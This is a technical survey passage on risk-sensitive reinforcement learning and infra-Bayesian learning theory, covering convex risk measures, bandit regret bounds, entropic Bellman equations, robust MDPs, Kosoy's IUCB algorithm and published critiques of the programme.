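The third row shows that units matter, because dividing the rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing γ by 100. The entropic measure of the mean therefore also approaches the expectation. In the last row, constant additivity gives h(X₁ + h(X₂)) = h(X₁) + h(X₂) for independent rewards, so recursion adds their separate values.

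Recursion and separate values can give different results once an action affects what the learner will face later. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2021) uses the recursive form because optimising a fixed risk measure of the total can produce plans that are no longer optimal when the learner re-evaluates them later.

### Bandits

In a *multi-armed bandit*, the learner chooses one of K actions, or "arms", in each round and sees its reward. Let hᵢ be the value of arm i's distribution and h* the highest of these. A common definition of regret over T rounds is

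Σ Δᵢ E[Tᵢ], where Δᵢ = h* − hᵢ

and Tᵢ is the number of times the learner pulls arm i. The benchmark is the value of the best arm under its true distribution, not a guarantee over a credal set.

Cassel and colleagues use a more demanding definition. They apply the risk measure to the list of rewards the learner received, and compare the result with that of an oracle who knows every distribution. The oracle may switch arms depending on the rewards it has already received. For example, over two rounds, Average Value at Risk at a level below 50% depends only on the smaller reward. After a first reward of x, the oracle therefore picks the arm with the highest expected value of min(x, X), where X is the arm's next reward, and this arm can vary with x.

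Over a long enough time, staying with one arm is optimal if mixing two reward distributions never gives a higher value than the better of them. Average Value at Risk has this property because its value is a supremum of expectations,

sup over z of (z − E[(z − X)⁺]/λ),

where (z − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of z, or zero. A supremum of expectations is convex in the distribution, although it is concave in the payoff. The entropic measure also has the property.

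Under some convex risk measures, a learner does better by mixing arms than by always playing the best one. Let h(X) = min(E[X], A(X) + 0.2), where A(X) is the Average Value at Risk of the reward X at 20%. This functional is monotone, concave and constant-additive, so −h is a convex risk measure. An arm that always pays 0.4 has value 0.4, and an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing has value 0.2. If the learner plays the risky arm in two ninths of the rounds and the safe arm in the rest, the mixed distribution has value 0.467. In *Risk-sensitive Bandits*, Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that mixtures are also optimal for several measures of variability that are not monotone, and designed algorithms that estimate the best proportions.

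When a single arm is best, the usual strategy is optimism. The learner calculates an upper confidence bound for the value of each arm and pulls the arm with the highest bound. An arm can have a high bound because it is good or because the learner has rarely tried it, so this strategy combines exploration with exploitation.

For a risk measure, the bound must cover the whole distribution rather than just the mean. If F̂ₙ is the share of n observed rewards at or below each level, and F is the true distribution function, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that

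P(sup |F̂ₙ − F| > x) ≤ 2 exp(−2nx²).

With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of x in the distribution function changes Average Value at Risk at level λ by at most x/λ. After 1,000 pulls, the error is at most about 0.043 with 95% confidence, so at λ = 0.2 the learner adds 0.215 to the estimated value. It would need 25,000 pulls to reduce this margin to 0.043.

This margin is safe but larger than necessary. The quantity (z − X)⁺ in the formula above is positive in only about a fraction λ of outcomes, so its variance is at most about λ. Dividing by λ therefore gives a standard error of roughly 1/√(λn) instead of 1/(λ√n). At the 20% level, the error is about 2.2 times its value at λ = 1, rather than five times.

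Cassel and colleagues applied this approach to a wide class of criteria. They prove that regret per round falls as √(log T/T), or as log T/T if the criterion is smooth enough, so total regret is about √(T log T) or log T, respectively. The method needs thinner tails for some risk measures than for others. For the entropic measure, exp(−γX) must have thin tails, so very large losses must be extremely rare.

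Their paper left lower bounds open. A later lower bound gives the least regret that any consistently good algorithm can have on a particular problem, to leading order:

Σ Δᵢ ln T / Dᵢ.

Here Dᵢ is the smallest relative entropy from arm i's distribution to one whose value is at least h*. If a small change to a bad arm's distribution would make the arm as good as the best one, Dᵢ is small and the learner needs many pulls to tell the two arms apart. With Dᵢ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the leading term is about 276 pulls.

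Chang (2026) proved in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* that a simple algorithm achieves this bound for every continuous risk functional. Before each pull, the algorithm gives random weights to each arm's past rewards, calculates the value of each reweighted sample, and pulls the arm with the highest value. Earlier error bounds were useless here because the number of weights grows with the data. Chang groups the rewards into a fixed number of bins, so the relevant number of weights stops growing. The theorem requires distributions with bounded density and thin tails, which excludes arms whose rewards are only 0 or 1.

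Tatlı and colleagues cover such arms, although with a weaker guarantee for optimistic algorithms. Their optimistic algorithm for Average Value at Risk has regret per round of order (log T/T)^(1/4). An algorithm that first samples all arms equally and then commits achieves log T/T, but it needs the size of the gap between the best options as an input.

### A Bellman equation for risk

In reinforcement learning, actions also affect the future. A *Markov decision process* has a set of states, and taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s, a) and leads to a random next state with distribution P(·|s, a). If rewards one step later count for β times as much, the recursive value of the best policy satisfies

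V(s) = max over a of (r(s, a) + β h_{s,a}(V)),

where h_{s,a} is the value functional for the next state. If h_{s,a} is an ordinary expectation, this is the standard Bellman equation.

Constant additivity and monotonicity are enough to give the equation a unique solution when β < 1. They imply the niveloid inequality, so changing V by at most d in every state changes h_{s,a}(V) by at most d and the right-hand side by at most βd. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess therefore converges to the solution.

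Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this objective with the entropic measure of the whole discounted total. Without discounting the two agree. With discounting, the second objective is

h_γ(r₀ + βr₁ + …) = r₀ + β h_{βγ}(r₁ + βr₂ + …),

so the learner's risk parameter falls from γ to βγ after one step and continues to fall. The best action in a state can then depend on how much time has passed. In the recursive form, γ stays the same, so one rule for choosing an action in each state is optimal at all times.

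Solving the equation exactly requires P and a manageable number of states. Coache and Jaimungal designed an *actor-critic* method for learners that have neither. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the recursive value of the actor's current policy. The learner then adjusts the actor in the direction that raises this value.

The dual description helps find the direction. When the worst-case distribution is unique, a small change in payoffs changes h by the expected change under that distribution. If a fair coin pays 1 on heads and γ = 1, the worst-case probability of heads is 0.269, so raising the prize by a small ε raises h by about 0.269ε. Coache and Jaimungal use duality to derive a recursive formula for the gradient of a dynamic convex risk measure, whereas earlier methods of this kind covered only coherent measures and policies that do not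 change over time. They tested their method on trading, hedging options and steering a robot around obstacles.

### The exponential price of rare failures

Such a learner needs more experience when the decisive events are rarer. Suppose a policy earns 10 over ten steps, except that with probability e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, it earns nothing. This failure lowers the expected reward by less than 0.0005, but for an entropic learner with γ = 1 it lowers the policy's value by 0.69, to 10 − ln 2 ≈ 9.31. The learner may have to try the policy tens of thousands of times to see the failure once. Over twenty steps with a total reward of 20, a failure with probability e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million, lowers the value by the same amount.

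Fei and colleagues proved in 2020 that this difficulty is unavoidable. In their setting, the learner plays K episodes of N steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Its regret is the sum over episodes of the best policy's entropic value minus that of the policy it used. For large K and N, every algorithm has regret on some problem of at least the order of

((e^(γN/2) − 1)/γ) · √(T ln T), where T = KN.

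The values themselves lie between 0 and N for every γ, so the exponential does not come from the choice of units.

Their algorithms had far worse guarantees, with a factor of about e^(3γN²). Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the way the proof handled errors. Each step could multiply the error in the estimated value by e^(γN), which over N steps gives e^(γN²). They worked with the exponential of the value instead. For a fixed policy,

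exp(−γV_n(s)) = E[exp(−γ(r + V_{n+1}(s′)))],

where n is the current step, r its reward and s′ the next state. Errors in this quantity grow by a factor of at most e^γ per step. They also gave the algorithms a smaller bonus for exploration near the end of an episode, when less reward is at stake. These changes reduced the exponential factor in the regret to e^(γN).

An exponential gap remained, since the lower bound has e^(γN/2). The gap looks different if the aim is to find a policy within ε of the best one, because the number of episodes needed grows roughly as the square of the regret factor. The known bounds then became e^(γN) from below and e^(2γN) from above. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed this gap. For small ε, their algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

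(SAN/ε²) · e^(γG),

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. G is the largest total reward that any episode can yield. If only the last of 100 steps can give a reward, G is at most 1 and the exponential factor is at most e^γ instead of e^(100γ).

Bahrami and colleagues achieved the same improvement for recursive values with discounting, assuming a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. With discount factor β, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − β), or about ten steps when β = 0.9. At that horizon and with γ = 1, their result reduces the exponential factor from e²⁰, about 485 million, to e¹⁰, about 22,000. Their bound still exceeds the lower bound by a power of the horizon.

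| Result | What it bounds | Exponential factor, upper bound | Exponential factor, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | Regret | e^(3γN²) | e^(γN/2) |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021 | Regret | e^(γN) | e^(γN/2) |
| Essakine and Vernade | Episodes to find a good policy | e^(γG) | e^(γG) |
| Bahrami and colleagues | Simulator samples | e^(γ/(1−β)) | e^(γ/(1−β)) |

A learner could avoid the exponential by choosing γ = 1/N, but this is the same as applying the entropic measure with γ = 1 to the mean reward. When rewards are independent, this learner is almost indifferent to risk in long episodes.

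Average Value at Risk of an episode's total does not have this problem, because no distribution in its credal set increases the probability of an event by more than a factor of 1/λ. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) proves a regret bound whose leading term grows as √(K/λ), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The result does not require the total reward to have a continuous distribution.

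Applying Average Value at Risk recursively reintroduces an exponential dependence on the number of steps. At the 20% level, each step can multiply a probability by 5, so over ten steps a path with probability 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million, can determine the whole value. A learner that sees only its own episodes would rarely observe that path. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies recursion for the family of functionals of the form sup over z of (E[v(X − z)] + z), which includes Average Value at Risk, mean-variance and the entropic measure.

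### Penalised robust decision processes

Engineers often describe caution as *robustness*. A robust decision process has a set of possible transition distributions, and the agent maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, replace the set with a penalty D. An imaginary opponent may use any transition distribution P̂ at each step, but the agent receives compensation that depends on how far P̂ is from the nominal distribution P. The agent chooses a policy to maximise

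inf over P̂ of E[Σ βᵗ(r_t + βD(P̂_t, P))],

where P̂_t is the opponent's distribution at step t for the current state and action.

They prove that this problem has the same values and the same optimal policy as the recursive risk-sensitive problem, provided that D is the minimal penalty of h_{s,a}. The opponent chooses separately at every step, so the overall minimum splits into one-step minima of

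E_P̂[V] + D(P̂, P),

and by duality each of these equals h_{s,a}(V). If D is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the problem becomes the ordinary robust one. If D is relative entropy divided by γ, it becomes the entropic one.

For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.99 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.01. With γ = 1, its entropic value is 4.60. In the robust version, the opponent raises the probability of the bad state to 99.6%, which leaves an expected value of 0.04, and the penalty adds 4.56. In either version, the agent would prefer an action that is certain to lead to a state worth 5.

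The equivalence depends on how one treats randomised policies. Zhang and colleagues first calculate the risk-adjusted value of each action and then average these values over the policy's choice of action. The older *Markov risk measures* apply the risk measure to that choice as well. The matching robust problem then generally has an uncertainty set that changes with the policy, and methods that improve the policy by small steps can get stuck. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the penalty does not depend on the policy, and they prove that exact gradient ascent then reaches the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

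Learning P more accurately does not weaken the opponent. After a million observations, the agent may be sure that the bad state has probability 1%, but it still values the action at 4.60. This makes sense if γ represents dislike of risk, but if γ represents distrust of the model, one would expect a good record of predictions to reduce that distrust.

### When misspecification concern responds to data

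The economist Giacomo Lanzani built a model in which an agent's concern about misspecification depends on how badly its models have fitted the data so far. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that many studies of economic agents with wrong models still assume that the agents maximise ordinary expected utility. Lanzani instead uses one of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' criteria for misspecification. The agent has a set Q of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It values an action by the average, over these models, of the action's multiplier value with θ = 1/γ_t, where γ_t is the agent's current level of concern.

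The measure of misfit is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares the highest probability that any distribution gives to the observed data with the highest that any model in Q gives. For t independent observations with observed frequencies p̂, the ratio equals

L_t = t · min over q in Q of R(p̂‖q).

If one of the models is correct, L_t does not grow in proportion to t. If all of them are wrong, it eventually does, at a rate given by the relative entropy between the truth and the nearest model.

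The agent's long-run behaviour depends on how it computes its concern, γ_t, from L_t. Suppose γ_t is proportional to L_t/t, the misfit per observation. An agent with a correct model then loses its concern and ends up maximising expected utility. If all its models are wrong and it settles on one action, γ_t approaches a positive number, so the agent ends up with a fixed multiplier preference. An agent less tolerant of unexplained evidence might divide L_t by something that grows more slowly than t. If all its models are wrong, its concern then grows without limit, and it judges actions by the worst outcome its models allow. If it divides by something that grows faster than t, it goes back to maximising expected utility even though its models are wrong.

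The agent may also never settle on an action. Suppose its only model gives a risky action a 0.6 chance of paying 1, but the true chance is 0.4. The agent knows that a safe action always pays 0.45. Each use of the risky action adds about 0.081 to L_t on average, and the safe action adds nothing. Let the agent's concern, γ_t, be 30 times L_t/t. If the agent always took the risky action, γ_t would approach 2.4, but the safe action becomes better once γ_t exceeds about 1.22. While the agent plays safe, t grows and L_t does not, so γ_t falls until the agent tries the risky action again.

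In the long run, this agent takes the risky action in about half of all rounds and earns 0.425 per round on average. An expected-utility maximiser with the same model would always take it and earn 0.40. The agent's concern therefore halves its shortfall from the safe action's 0.45, but its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

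## Infra-Bayesian regret and what non-crisp beliefs add to learning

An agent whose only model is wrong can lose reward in every round, even if the data make it more cautious. Kosoy and Appel instead give the agent hypotheses that can be true without being complete. In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy worked out what such an agent can learn in a multi-armed bandit, a simple setting.

### A credal set for each arm

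Each hypothesis assigns a fixed credal set to every arm. The learner knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round, the learner picks an arm x. Murphy sees x and picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to x. His choice can change from round to round and depend on the full history. The learner then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward r(x, y).

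The guaranteed value v(x) of an arm is its smallest expected reward over the credal set. Regret over T rounds is

T · (max over x of v(x)) − E[total reward],

where Murphy plays to make the regret as large as possible. The benchmark is what someone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis but not Murphy's choices.

In Kosoy's example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, and the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The learner can estimate the total but leaves the split to Murphy. If drivers wait 10 seconds on the way to the beach and 20 on the way to the cinema, the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema.

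A two-armed bandit shows how infra-Bayesian learning differs from risk-averse learning. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.4, and arm B gives either 1 or 0. A risk-averse learner assumes that B's probability of giving 1 is fixed and can learn that it is, say, 0.5. If it evaluates its mean reward over the rounds by Average Value at Risk at the 20% level, it prefers B once there are enough rounds. An infra-Bayesian learner's only hypothesis may be that B's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, in which case Murphy can choose 0.3 in every round.

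| Rounds | Average Value at Risk of B's mean reward, chance fixed at 0.5 | Worst-case expectation of B's mean reward, chance between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.493 | 0.3 |

The credal set gives Murphy the same options in every round. Observation doesn't help, because even if B has paid half the time so far, Murphy can still lower its chance in the next round. The infra-Bayesian learner stays with A and has no regret, since A earns the benchmark of 0.4 per round. But it earns 0.1 less per round, forever, than someone who knows that B's chance is always 0.5.

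A more specific hypothesis can change this. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses may be true at once. An algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis then earns nearly the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees. If the learner also has the hypothesis that B's chance is always 0.5, and that hypothesis is true, the learner must eventually earn about 0.5 per round.

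*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes that Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits with an adversary, has low regret in this sense when there are finitely many arms. Over time, Exp3 does nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight. The arm with the highest guaranteed value earns at least that value on average whatever Murphy does, so Exp3 also nearly matches the benchmark. With K arms, its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound gives no guarantee for the city, which can choose from infinitely many light timings.

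### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), can handle infinitely many arms if the hypotheses have a linear structure. Each credal set must consist of all distributions whose expected outcome satisfies equations that are linear in the expected outcome and in a vector θ that identifies the hypothesis. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema. Ordinary linear bandits are the special case in which the equations fix the expected reward of every arm.

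The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, which at first contains all of them, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the hypothesis in the set with the highest guaranteed value.
2. Pull the best arm under that hypothesis again and again, and keep the average of the outcomes.
3. Stop when this average can rule out a large part of the set.
4. Discard every hypothesis that is too far from fitting the average.

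"Too far" means more than η/√τ after τ pulls, where η sets the level of confidence. The learner stops in step 3 when some remaining hypothesis is at least 2(Z + 1)η/√τ away, where Z is the dimension of the space that contains θ.

As long as the learner keeps pulling the same arm, the average outcome nearly fits the optimistic hypothesis. The average reward is then close to or above the value that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as high as the value the true hypothesis guarantees. When the learner stops, it narrows the set substantially in some direction, which can happen only about Z² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the set is too thin to matter. The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true, because Murphy may never use some of the available options, but then the learner doesn't need to know about them.

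Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

(R/s) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T + C · Z²,

where C is the range of the rewards. The table explains the other parameters and gives the lower bounds known in 2024 for any coefficient of √T.

| Parameter | Meaning | Growth in Kosoy's bound | Growth that no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Dimension of the hypothesis space | Z² | Z |
| W | Number of equations | W^(5/6) | None known |
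| R | Largest size of a hypothesis, in a norm based on its equations | R | R^(1/3) |
| s | Sine of the angle between the credal sets and the edge of the outcome space | 1/s | Faster than (1/s)^β for every β < 1/2 |

Suppose the possible expected outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts them to a line. If the line passes 0.6 from the centre, s = 0.8. If it passes 0.995 from the centre, it almost misses the disc and s is about 0.1. In the second case, a small error in the line's position greatly changes which part of the line lies inside the disc, and so changes the worst case.

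Kosoy showed that we can't simply replace the equations with inequalities. In one family of examples, the hypotheses approach half-spaces in D dimensions as s goes to zero, and the regret can grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), or T^0.9 when D = 21. Intuitively, the learner can infer more about an unknown plane from a point known to lie on it than from a point known only to lie on one side. The hypothesis that B's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 uses inequalities, so IUCB's guarantee doesn't cover it if the learner sees only rewards, though Exp3 still works with two arms.

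Regret can be much lower if there is a positive *gap*. This means that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends a wrong arm, the expected outcomes it allows for that arm are at least a distance g from those allowed by the true hypothesis. Pulling the arm then exposes the error whatever Murphy does. The regret is of order

(R²/s²) · W^(5/3) · Z⁴ · (ln T)/g + C · Z²,

again up to logarithmic factors in the other parameters. A simple sufficient condition is that the best arm's lowest expected reward exceeds every worse arm's highest by at least g. If the best arm guarantees 0.6, a worse arm whose expected reward can range from 0.3 to 0.5 meets this condition with g = 0.1, but one that ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 does not.

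### Games and longer decisions

Research on games had already led to a similar benchmark. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that plays many episodes of several steps against an opponent whose actions it can't see. They proved that competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight can take exponentially many episodes. In their example, the learner must get a hidden sequence of bits right to earn a high reward, and the opponent scrambles the intermediate states so that the learner gets no information from them. With 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences.

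They therefore compared the learner with the value of the game, the most it could guarantee if it knew the rules. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value and chooses actions by exponential weights, much as Exp3 does. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) over T episodes, regardless of how many actions the opponent has. We can regard the opponent as Murphy choosing from a credal set at every step, so this is also an infra-Bayesian guarantee, as Kosoy has pointed out.

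Appel and Kosoy's framework covers both this problem and linear bandits. Their algorithm first makes a forecast for every action, then considers the hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the forecast. It picks a random mixture of actions that limits its regret under all of those hypotheses. The distance from a forecast to a hypothesis is the distance to the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's credal set, so a vague hypothesis is close to many forecasts.

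The algorithm's learning speed depends on the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, which is roughly the smallest regret per round that the learner can guarantee against hypotheses within a distance ε of the forecast. Hypotheses slightly farther away count partially. If good forecasts are available and the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If it shrinks as √ε, the upper bound is T^(3/4). If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves regret of order T^p for any p < 1.

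The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market when the forecast lies outside its credal set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept making a profit would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible, so the forecast can't keep falling outside the credal set of a true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the forecast overestimates the reward. Without this bettor, the market might keep predicting a reward of 0.9 from an arm that pays 0.8 if the true hypothesis only guarantees at least 0.7.

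For linear bandits, this method reduces the factor Z² in Kosoy's bound to Z, which matches the growth in the lower bound. For learning over episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, it gives regret of order H√(S³AT). This grows more slowly than T^(2/3), but if we ignore constants and logarithms and scale the rewards alike, the new bound becomes lower only after about S⁷A episodes, or 50 million for ten states and five actions. Unlike Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, Tian and colleagues' is also fast to run.

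The value of a game is a low benchmark when the opponent plays badly. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, replaced it with the value the learner could guarantee if the opponent were limited to the policies it used. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark is the best response to that policy, and regret grows as √T. The growth rate rises smoothly to T^(2/3) as the opponent varies its policy more. In November 2026, *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* improved the rate for this stronger benchmark to √K, where K is the number of episodes. This result allows the opponent to choose its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's.

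Kosoy and Pathak asked when a learner can also compute its choices quickly. They found a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear bandits whose arms and outcomes both form balls. They proved a bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T after they gave it their notes. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, for example if the outcomes form a simplex, as probability distributions over a finite set do. Computing the best arm is then hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis.

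### Why crisp beliefs have been enough

All of these infra-Bayesian guarantees use crisp beliefs. IUCB needs a narrower class, credal sets defined by equations, which Kosoy calls *affine*. Kosoy has written that the first results on learning pointed towards this class, and that it might also allow efficient algorithms. Other parts of the research programme seemed to favour cohomogeneous beliefs, and Kosoy did not know which class an agent would ultimately need.

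Kosoy was not sure that guarantees of this kind depended on a good update rule, as someone had suggested, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. The later results are consistent with this view. IUCB discards hypotheses that don't fit the data, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm moves wealth between bettors, but neither uses the infra-Bayesian update. In a bandit, each round ends before the next choice, so there is no unfinished plan to abandon. In Appel and Kosoy's version of episodic learning, the learner chooses a policy for the whole episode in advance, so it doesn't have to re-evaluate it halfway through.

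Penalties do appear inside Kosoy and Pathak's faster algorithm. It gives each arm the score

min over y of (r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)),

where y is a possible average outcome, λ is about √T, and p is small if the learner has already seen similar outcomes from similar arms. This has the form of a variational preference, although every hypothesis is crisp. Suppose T = 10,000, so λ = 100. An outcome with reward 0.2 and p = 0.01 gives a total of 1.2, and one with reward 0.5 and p = 0.001 gives 0.6. The worse outcome is unfamiliar, so for now the learner gives it less weight. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score until n · p reaches 1, where p now belongs to the average of the n outcomes since it started on that arm. It can therefore abandon an arm quickly after a big surprise. The earlier T^(2/3) version used a sharp boundary between plausible and implausible outcomes and blocks of fixed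 length.

Penalties in the hypotheses themselves could give a guarantee that weakens gradually as the hypothesis becomes less accurate. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm pays with probability at least 0.4 in every round, but in one round out of a hundred the probability is actually 0. The arm still earns at least 0.396 per round on average, but the crisp hypothesis is false, so it guarantees nothing. If we add a penalty of 0.4 − q to any probability q below 0.4, the arm's value is still 0.4, and its average reward is at least 0.4 minus the average penalty of 0.004. Appel and Kosoy mention earlier work with similar bounds for ordinary models, in which regret includes a term proportional to T and to the models' distance from the truth. None of the infra-Bayesian papers proves a regret bound for penalised hypotheses.

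### An agent that keeps the constants

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that uses a-measures and updates their constants, with its own payoff as the off-history utility. With a single a-measure, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

The "trap bandit" tests what happens when the agent has to learn. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It also doesn't know whether the world is safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves the choice between safe and risky to Murphy and uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

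| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median final regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Under those settings, a wrong pull loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and 0.4 in a safe one, so the infra-Bayesian agent made one wrong pull in a typical risky run and 99 in a typical safe one. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled the trapped arm about 63 times in a typical risky run.

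On these figures, a Bayesian who knows which arm gives a reward more often will avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. So in risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms only Bayesians who are nearly sure that the world is safe. When the world is safe, those Bayesians do far better than the infra-Bayesian agent. If 1% of worlds are risky and such a Bayesian has a regret of about 600 in each, this adds only about 6 to its average regret, which is still much less than 39.6.

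Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret remains linear. In a safe world, the agent loses 0.4 in nearly every round and never finds out that the world is safe, because it avoids the arm that would reveal this. By Kosoy's definition it has almost no regret, since the most anyone can guarantee when Murphy chooses the world is 0.3 per round. If "safe" and "risky" were two separate hypotheses, an algorithm with low regret under both would have to find out which was true. What the agent can learn therefore depends on whether the designer places uncertainty within a hypothesis or between hypotheses.

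The same choice explains why the agent in the earlier interval bandit never leaves arm 2. Exp3 would have been a stronger comparison there than a Bayesian agent with a badly chosen prior, because in the long run Exp3 also earns at least about 0.4 per round and would switch to arm 1 if that arm consistently gave higher rewards.

The experiments don't show that the constants changed any decision, and Aryal and colleagues report no run without them. In the interval bandit, past outcomes don't help predict the next round, so arm 2 is the best choice with or without constants. In the trap bandit, an agent that knew which arm gave a reward more often and simply conditioned each distribution would value that arm at −9.3 in the worst case and the other at 0.3, so it would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

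### Objections to the guarantees

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", although the theory may be getting closer to the problem. The author, who had spent three months of a research fellowship on infra-Bayesianism, published a less technical and mostly critical companion post in 2023. That post describes an imposing formalism with surprisingly few results, but calls the output impressive for a theory that only about two people had worked on. It advises newcomers to try the problems in their own way before spending months on the measure theory.

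In the discussion of that post, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a goal rather than a specific algorithm. Kosoy cited Tian and colleagues' result, along with the bandit results then in preparation, as evidence that good bounds exist for natural classes of hypotheses. No such bound was known for worlds the agent observes only in part, but Kosoy thought one very likely existed. Kosoy also noted that running Exp3 over whole policies easily gives some bound, but called this blind trial and error, when the point is to exploit regularities in the world. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies to try.

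Results since 2023 partly address the complaint that there were too few. They cover bandits and repeated episodes in which the agent sees the state and starts afresh each time, but not partially observed environments or those where one mistake can do permanent harm.

The post's other main objection is about relevance. Its author expects the first dangerous AI systems to be a patchwork of heuristics, far from any idealised agent, and compares them to Napoleon. He had goals and some foresight, but his opponents would have gained little from knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making. A regret bound does not answer this objection, because it applies only to agents that achieve it.

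One commenter doubted that the theory contributes anything to Newcomb's problem. In Aryal and colleagues' version, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Infra-Bayesians had handled such problems with the "Nirvana trick", which assigns infinite utility to any situation where the prediction is wrong, so that Murphy never chooses it. The commenter objected that one could just as well exclude these situations by hand.

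Kosoy replied that beliefs outside the crisp class make the infinite utility unnecessary, because the measure can vanish in those situations. Suppose the predictor is perfect and we divide the payoffs by 11, so the best outcome is worth 1. If the belief is crisp and Murphy decides whether the opaque box is full, taking that box alone is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1/11, so the agent takes both. Now give every wrong prediction the a-measure with λ = 0 and b = 1. Murphy has no reason to choose it, so taking the opaque box alone is worth 10/11 and taking both is still worth 1/11. Here the constant b does change the decision, although the designer still has to specify that wrong predictions don't happen.

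Kosoy's main reply was that the point of these problems is learning. A classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in some repeated games of this kind, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds under a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do after an observation with probability zero. Kosoy was inclined to accept failure in the remaining cases, because a learner has to discard a hypothesis after seeing something impossible under it. The commenter expected agents to learn to solve those cases too, but Kosoy suspected this is impossible.
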